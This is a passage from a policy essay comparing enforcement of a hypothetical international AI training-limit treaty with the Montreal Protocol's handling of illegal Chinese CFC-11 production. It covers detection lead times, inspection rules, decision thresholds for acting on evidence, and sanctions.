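Building a large site also takes time, and satellites can photograph the construction before any training begins. If a site takes a year to build and its purpose is clear halfway through, inspectors gain six months' warning. That is six times as long as a training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents would take to reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

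These arguments are fairly convincing for a project that aims to overtake the lawful developers, but much weaker for one that only wants a model above a fixed limit. The slowdown estimate is for research, and a violator that already knows how to train the model needs no new discoveries, so it could finish within the times in the table. It could also start from a model that anyone can download. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would pass Scher and colleagues' 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of such models in about seven hours.

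Construction also gives less warning for smaller sites. A violator might install 10,000 H100s in an existing warehouse and need outdoor work only for power and cooling. If the chips were already running lawful jobs in a declared data centre, the violator would not have to build anything. The argument from construction time is strongest at 10^27, where a violator in a hurry needs a very large site, and weak at 10^24.

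Even if the project is slow, catching it late may not help, because the owners of a finished model can copy it to another building in minutes or hours and start using it the same day. Closing a CFC-11 plant stops it from causing new emissions, apart from leaks from the foam already made, but closing a data centre doesn't stop people from using a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

Whether the copy is immediately dangerous depends partly on the hardware available to run it. A commenter who favoured dismantling most of the world's AI chips argued that a stolen lead would then be worth little, because the violators would first have to build the computers and robots their model needed, and others would notice. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, lawful data centres and a robot industry keep growing, so a government could load its secret model onto some of those machines and have a great deal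 of computing power almost immediately. The surplus of lawful compute, which helps honest developers stay ahead during training, could therefore also help a violator deploy its model.

The parties could give themselves more time by making an undeclared site or an unexplained stock of chips a violation in itself, though they would have to accept more false alarms. NOAA's team spent almost two years ruling out innocent explanations after it first reported the anomaly, and this care made the eventual finding hard to dismiss. With AI, an early visit to a suspicious building could replace some of that analysis. A visit after the training run is over could still establish a violation, but inspectors would have no reliable way to show they had found every copy of the model.

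## How exposure led to correction

The makers of CFC-11 only had to stop producing the gas to end the violation. Most seem to have done so within about a year of NOAA's publication, although no treaty body ordered them to stop or named the country responsible.

### The parties' response in Vienna

Delegates met in Vienna from 11 to 14 July 2018, eight weeks after the *Nature* paper appeared and a few days after the Environmental Investigation Agency released its report on Chinese foam makers. The treaty's scientists warned that if emissions stayed at their recent level, the ozone layer would recover nine years late worldwide and 30 years late over Antarctica, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 July 2018* (2018). Samoa's delegate said that small island states would have wasted their efforts if the big producers were not complying.

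Japan came closest to threatening a penalty. It said it might find it difficult to maintain its current support for the Multilateral Fund if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. The fund pays developing countries to give up ozone-depleting substances, and Yang notes that China has received the largest share of its money.

On the last day, the Chinese delegation denounced the agency's report and praised the scientists' paper. It then suggested that scientists could informally warn the governments concerned before publishing, so that enforcement could begin sooner. An early warning would help a government that did not know about the breach, but it would give a complicit government time to hide the evidence.

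China was already acting on the report it had denounced. Chinese officials told the Environmental Investigation Agency's campaigners in Vienna that they were following up leads the agency had sent them before publishing the report. The authorities demolished two illegal CFC-11 plants the same month.

A record 60 parties sponsored a draft decision that named no country. It asked the treaty's expert panels to investigate, and asked every party to make sure its own phase-out was holding and to report any possible deviation. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, some developed countries were frustrated that a few violators could undo what they had paid for. But many delegates thought it would be wrong to focus on one party when cheap CFC-11 and a black market might be a wider problem.

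The parties adopted a decision along these lines in Quito in November. By then, more evidence pointed to eastern China. The Chinese delegation described its enforcement work and admitted that its monitoring was weak, without dwelling on the remaining uncertainty. Yang concludes that this openness reassured the other parties and helped China avoid formal attribution and any penalty.

### What China changed

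China described its measures to the other parties in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (UNEP, 2019). Inspectors visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and tested products from 394 of them with portable detectors. After laboratory tests, the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 each.

The two plants demolished in July were well hidden. One stood behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning. It held 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, but no production records. The other was in an unused machine works in Henan. In May 2019 the authorities destroyed a third plant, also in Henan, in a resin maker's idle workshop. All three discoveries led to criminal cases.

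In a second campaign in the summer of 2019, inspectors visited 656 companies and tested products from 322. They sent samples from 37 of these, or 11%, for laboratory testing, apparently because portable detectors had flagged them. The first campaign had found CFC-11 at ten companies, or 2.5% of those tested. The inspectors may have chosen targets better the second time, since they concentrated on 11 provinces. But some foam makers may still have been using the gas, or old stocks of it, after global emissions had fallen.

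The most promising measure targeted the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. The 16 companies that produce it as a by-product are much easier to supervise than some 3,500 foam makers. In 2018 Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, urged the government to concentrate on carbon tetrachloride, according to Feng in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. From June 2019 the ministry sent teams to all 16 companies in two-week shifts, so that someone was watching every day. It also required the companies to install automatic meters.

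The legal changes took longer. Yang lists inspection guidelines in 2020, a technical standard for detecting banned substances in 2021, and an amended regulation in 2024 that substantially raised penalties and added new offences. Together these measures met every suggestion in the Environmental Investigation Agency's report. The ministry also invited the agency to a discussion of enforcement in 2018 and to its Ozone Day event in 2019.

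China did all this without accepting how large the violation had been. In May 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reported an industry association's calculation that sales of legal foaming agents matched the country's foam output, which made significant use of CFC-11 "impossible". It also cited official figures that China had dealt with 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes. The unexplained emissions were about 150 times that amount every year. If closing the case had required a full confession, it might still be open.

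### Whether exposure caused the fall

Global CFC-11 emissions in 2018 were 70 ± 10 Gg, about the same as the average for the previous four years. In 2019 they fell by 18 ± 6 Gg, or 26%, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. Emissions from eastern China were 10 ± 3 Gg lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017.

Most accounts credit the exposure for the fall in emissions. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the studies and investigations led China to crack down. In 2021 the Environmental Investigation Agency said the fall would have been impossible without "a concerted global response". NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* infers from the speed of the fall that governments, including China's, had stepped up enforcement. The agency did the fieldwork and the NRDC writer contributed to one of the 2021 studies, so both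 had some reason to favour this explanation.

The timing supports the view that exposure led to the correction. The difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres seems to have begun shrinking around the middle of 2018, though the weather makes the date uncertain, and by early 2019 concentrations were falling faster at every remote station. If, say, the breach had a one-in-six chance of ending in any given year without publicity, its collapse in the year after publication would be quite a coincidence, though not an impossible one.

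The strongest evidence against this explanation is that production may have started falling before the *Nature* paper was published. Eastern China's emissions of the two gases linked to CFC-11 production fell before its CFC-11 emissions did, CFC-12 around 2016 and carbon tetrachloride around 2017. NOAA (2021) takes these results to suggest that CFC production in the region fell during 2017–2018. CFC-11 emissions could have fallen later because foam makers kept using stored CFC-11 for a while. If production did start falling that early, the paper cannot have caused the first part of the decline.

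Domestic enforcement might have led to the correction. Shandong had been closing illegal plants since 2013, and Feng reports that in January 2018, four months before the paper appeared, the environment ministry published a document stressing strict controls on ozone-depleting substances. NOAA's team had presented the anomaly at scientific meetings in 2016 and 2017, but nothing suggests Chinese regulators noticed.

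The early drop is not conclusive, however. Manufacturers can produce CFC-11 with little CFC-12, and many other industries emit carbon tetrachloride. Production may also have moved, since two of the three plants the authorities found were in Henan, further inland than the provinces where emissions had risen most. Chipperfield and colleagues also report that global CFC-12 emissions fell by 38 ± 15% between 2018 and 2019, which suggests that some production continued until 2018 in places where the stations could not detect it. The most likely explanation is that production in eastern China was already declining and that exposure made the decline much faster and more widespread.

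Seizures can explain very little of the fall in eastern China's annual emissions, since the 42.9 tonnes of CFC-11 that the authorities found at the three plants equal less than half a percent of it. Closing the plants mattered more, but if each could make at most 2 Gg a year, the upper end of Liu and colleagues' range for small plants, the closures removed no more than 6 Gg of annual production. Many other producers and users must have stopped without police action against them.

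The fines were probably too small to persuade foam makers to stop. Companies told investigators that using CFC-11 saved them $150 a tonne, so a foam maker using 100 tonnes a year would have saved about $15,000. A fine of $34,000 outweighs that saving only if the chance of being fined in a given year is above 44%, but the authorities fined six of the 1,172 companies they inspected. Fear of prison or closure may have been more effective, and the difficulty of finding a supplier once producers became nervous may have been too.

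It also helped that foam makers had alternatives. HCFC-141b was legal, though scarce and more expensive. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports an increase that is consistent with some foam makers returning to it, although older products also release the gas. The newest substitutes are less harmful but expensive, and an industry insider told Feng that foreign companies had a monopoly on them.

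The Chinese government had little to lose by stopping the cheating. Small firms kept the savings, while the government risked its reputation and perhaps some of the Multilateral Fund's money. If the government did not know how much CFC-11 its foam makers were using, the exposure also gave it information it needed to enforce its own law. The case is therefore good evidence that exposure can work when a government has no stake in the violation, but we can infer little from it about what happens when a government does.

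### Whether the pressure lasted

After the embarrassment over CFC-11, China tightened controls on a related gas, at least on paper. IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, reports that from 15 September 2021 the environment ministry prohibited factories from releasing HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. Factories had to destroy it as far as practicable and install storage or take other measures to prevent emergency releases.

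Yet Yang writes that scientists have been finding unexpected HFC-23 emissions since 2022. The gap between measured and reported emissions is a worldwide figure, so it does not show who released the gas. China is the main suspect because it is the largest producer of the chemicals involved. In 2024 the United States proposed a decision, China submitted its own draft, and the parties negotiated a compromise. Yang sees the process as a sign that other countries were targeting China.

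HFC-23 should be easier to control than CFC-11, because it comes from factories that the authorities already license and inspect, whereas the CFC-11 makers were hiding in disused workshops. But companies have to pay to destroy HFC-23 and can vent it for free. Under an earlier United Nations scheme, companies could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, and some produced more of it to collect the credits. Their behaviour seems to have depended more on how much money they stood to gain or lose under each rule than on any general willingness to comply.

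The evidence on carbon tetrachloride is similar. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* puts the region's emissions at 7.6 ± 1.7 Gg a year, no lower than in 2011–2012, before the CFC-11 violation escalated. The likely sources include machinery and chemical manufacturing, so the emissions are not a sign that CFC-11 production has resumed, but they do show that two years of closer supervision had not stopped the leaks. The pressure of 2018 seems to have corrected the CFC-11 violation without making the whole industry reliable.

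### Who would want to stop an AI breach

A government that learns of a forbidden training run may be much less willing to end it than China was to close a few chemical plants. Its willingness depends largely on who is responsible for the run.

| | Foam makers using CFC-11 | A company defying its government | A government's own AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Small firms, by about $150 a tonne | The company and its investors | The state, perhaps militarily |
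| What the government loses by stopping it | Slightly cheaper foam | A leading firm's progress, perhaps a useful model | The advantage it broke the agreement to get |
| Lawful alternative | HCFC-141b and other foaming agents | Smaller or licensed training runs | None that gives the same lead |
| Who can search the site | National inspectors and police | National inspectors and police | Foreign inspectors, if the state admits them |

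The closest parallel to the CFC-11 case is a company that breaks the limit against its government's wishes. The government has signed an agreement that the company is endangering, and it can send the police. Other states might do best to pass on their evidence privately, as the Environmental Investigation Agency did, and give the government a few days to act before they speak publicly. They would need a way to watch the site in the meantime, in case the government warned the company.

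But a company able to train a frontier model is much more important to its country than a foam maker in Shandong. It may employ thousands of people, supply the armed forces and have friends in the ministry responsible for punishing it. The government may also want what the company has made. The Chinese government had no use for the 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 that were confiscated, and the authorities destroyed them. A confiscated model could be extremely useful. The government could announce that it had closed the project but keep a copy, and so benefit from a violation it hadn't known about when it began.

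Shame has the least effect on a government running the project itself. If its leaders believe that a lead in AI will bring lasting military superiority, they may accept years of criticism for it. The nuclear case that Scher and colleagues discuss is a discouraging precedent, because other states found North Korea's violation but could not end it. Intelligence from member states led the International Atomic Energy Agency to demand a special inspection of the country's undeclared plutonium production. North Korea eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its programme despite United Nations sanctions.

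States' willingness to cooperate also depends on how long they expect a lead in AI to last. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance. Such a deal is plausible if both expect any lead to be temporary, because each then gains more from being warned than from surprising the other. If the leading country thinks its advantage could become permanent, it has no reason to accept monitoring. After a violation, a state that expects rivals to catch up within months may likewise prefer to settle the matter, while one that expects to win outright may prefer to finish the training run.

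Pressure could take other forms. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, countries could keep using AI chips that inspectors can monitor, and might receive access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that depends on imported chips or foreign data centres would have something to lose, as China did with the Multilateral Fund. Other states would have much less power over the United States, or over China if it can make enough chips for itself.

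### How sure states need to be

Some delegates in Vienna asked why they hadn't heard about the emissions until six years after the first signs. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, one answer was that the scientists had to be sure their case was "air tight" before the parties would believe them. That standard was sensible for a gas that does its damage over decades, but with AI it could mean that nobody acts until the forbidden model is finished.

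The certainty that a state needs should depend on what it intends to do. Let F be the harm done by acting against an innocent state, and M the harm done by failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is the better choice when the probability of a breach is higher than

F ÷ (F + M)

An unnecessary inspection causes some embarrassment and may reveal a few secrets. If missing a real breach would be 19 times as bad as that, inspectors should visit when the probability of a breach passes 5%. A military strike on an innocent data centre could kill people and start a war. If that would be four times as bad as missing a breach, the probability should be above 80% before a state attacks. In the earlier example of a large data centre missing from a state's declaration, the probability was about 77%. That would easily justify a visit but not an attack, and the visit would remove much of the remaining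 doubt.

Governments will disagree about F and M even when they agree about the evidence. MIRI, which published the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, believes that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. For a government that shares this view, M is so large that even a fairly small chance of a breach might justify a strike. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would see the same strike as unprovoked aggression.

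The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 show how such disagreements can persist. Instruments at the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed inspecting suspicious events. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that no technical expert had calculated either number. Each was a government's political judgement about how much doubt it could accept and how much risk of spying by inspectors it would tolerate.

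A limit on inspections also means that states need to be more certain before they use one. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Suppose that satellites and informants identify 200 suspicious sites a year in that country, and that one is violating the agreement but looks no different from the rest. Inspectors would have a 10% chance of visiting it in the first year and, if it stayed under suspicion, about a 41% chance within five. To do better, they would need evidence good enough to rank the sites, and some of the best evidence may be secret.

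The CFC-11 measurements were public, so governments that distrusted NOAA could ask other scientists to check them. But an intelligence agency may be unwilling to reveal an intercepted message even to allies. Scher and colleagues propose that parties send such material to a special division of the treaty's technical body, which would protect its source and could recommend an inspection. This might work if the inspection produced evidence that everyone could see. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would say the intelligence was invented, and the accuser might be unable to defend it.

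### What would follow a finding

Research on verifying AI agreements focuses mostly on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, estimate how small a data centre searchers could find, and Harack and colleagues examine how states could check each other's computing. These studies barely cover what the other parties should do after they find a violation. Daley's example at least requires the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be.

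*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposal by Scher and colleagues, is much more specific. A party that suspects another of a breach must notify both that party and the treaty's Executive Council. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to the Council.

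Five days is very fast for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the proposal's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A party that needs to act sooner can instead request a challenge inspection directly. If the Council approves, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. These measures should stop people from driving away with the chips, but they would do less to stop them from sending a copy of the model over the internet.

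The Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The inspection article makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. The two governments might refuse to accept a similar rule for AI, but without one, challenge inspections would be least useful against the two states most able to cheat.

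If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Taking away hardware seems the most fitting because it reduces the violator's ability to try again, but it does not recover a finished model. Leaving the agreement would not let the violator keep using its large chip clusters, because a party must give a year's notice and, during that year, remove the clusters or make them permanently unusable.

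Scher and colleagues call the last resort Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres. A state may take them when there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it should try milder measures first. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties agree not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action, but the article does not require the Council's approval in advance.

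Oddly, these rules let a single state bomb a data centre on its own judgement of the evidence but require the whole Council's agreement to inspect one. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to do nothing or act outside the treaty's inspection system, with less information than an inspection would have given it. Scher and colleagues reply in part that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that they set short deadlines so that parties would be willing to wait. The deadlines will not help much if one member can block a decision. States would be less tempted to bomb a data centre if the accused state could not veto an inspection.

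In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, either the United States or China could destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own by doing so. One critic objects that the project's plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, the two presidents resolve a disagreement over a new training method by bargaining, threatening and shouting at each other. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce outcomes that don't simply reflect which side is stronger.

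A member of the project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. The group thinks even a loose arrangement, with open research and governments handling each problem as it arises, would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but the CFC-11 case gives only limited support for improvising. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed on a non-compliance procedure in 1992, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes, but they settled this case without formally holding China responsible. That worked with a government willing to correct the violation and a problem that could wait until November.

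The critic also objects that the evidence might be less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other has radar. For AI, the warning might be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. A government would then have to decide whether to destroy much of its own economy based on their report, and its rival would have to guess what it would decide.
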